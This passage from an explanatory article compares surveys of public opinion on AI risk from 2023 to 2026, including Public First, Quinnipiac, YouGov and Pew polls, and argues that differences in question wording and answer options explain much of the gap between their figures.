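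The figures for a ban on research, 20% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, don't show a trend either, because the answer options changed from a seven-point scale to a choice between now, later and never. Other questions stayed the same, so their results are easier to compare. The share of people who thought AI was developing faster than they expected rose from 38% to 54%. The share expecting human-level AI by the end of the 2030s was almost unchanged, at 49% and then 47%.

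Surveys by other pollsters give an idea of how much wording matters. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about extinction within 10 and 50 years, so its results can't be directly compared with answers about a century. In a British survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9% of adults would report AI as a risk, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

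Quinnipiac asked about concern and Public First asked about probability, so the difference between these numbers doesn't show that fear had multiplied. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction has good reason to be concerned, and would count among Quinnipiac's 73% but not among Public First's 21% or 24%. Better evidence of change comes from one pollster asking the same question repeatedly. YouGov (2023) had tracked British views of the top threats to human survival for six years when the share choosing AI rose by ten points in 2023.

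### Polling in 2026

Public First's two reports describe people who had little experience of modern AI. In 2024, only about one UK adult in seven regularly used a chatbot. The *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 survey of nearly 3,000 people, found that 69% were concerned about the direction of AI and 80% did not trust the government to manage it. It presents these results in campaign language, such as "Decision-makers haven't caught up", so its results deserve the same scrutiny as ITIF's.

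American opinion in 2026 looks broadly similar to what Public First found in Britain in 2024. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

Public First has continued to poll on AI, though Wride's name is less visible in this work. In *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (Bezalel, 2026), the firm announced a survey of 2,004 UK adults, conducted between 2 and 7 January, about how AI had changed the internet. It covered scams, online fraud and how people would like to verify things online. Tools for Humanity sells a way for people to prove online that they are human, so it had an interest in the answers. The notice links to the tables but gives no results, and it doesn't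 mention Wride.

The other recent survey is the April 2026 edition of the firm's poll for POLITICO. Opinion Today (2026), a newsletter that lists new polls, gives the original article's title as *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas that voters don't fully support* and names five POLITICO journalists as its authors; Wride is not among them. The article, which also circulated as *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (Politico, 2026), credits the poll to "independent firm Public First".

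In that poll, 44% of Americans said that AI was developing too quickly. This was the most common answer, but other polls found much higher figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) put it at 65% around the end of May. In October, Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that a survey by the research centre AP-NORC had also found a majority. A gap of about 20 points is too large to be sampling error, and opinion is unlikely to have dipped in April and recovered by June.

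Differences in the wording or answer options seem more likely to explain Public First's lower figure than its use of an online panel. YouGov also uses an online panel, and its result is almost identical to that of Pew, which recruits its panel at random. Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and still found a clear majority for "too quickly". Public First may have offered more ways to avoid taking a side, or its panel may be unusually comfortable with technology. Until someone compares the full questions, the 44% is a poor guide to how many Americans think AI is moving too fast.
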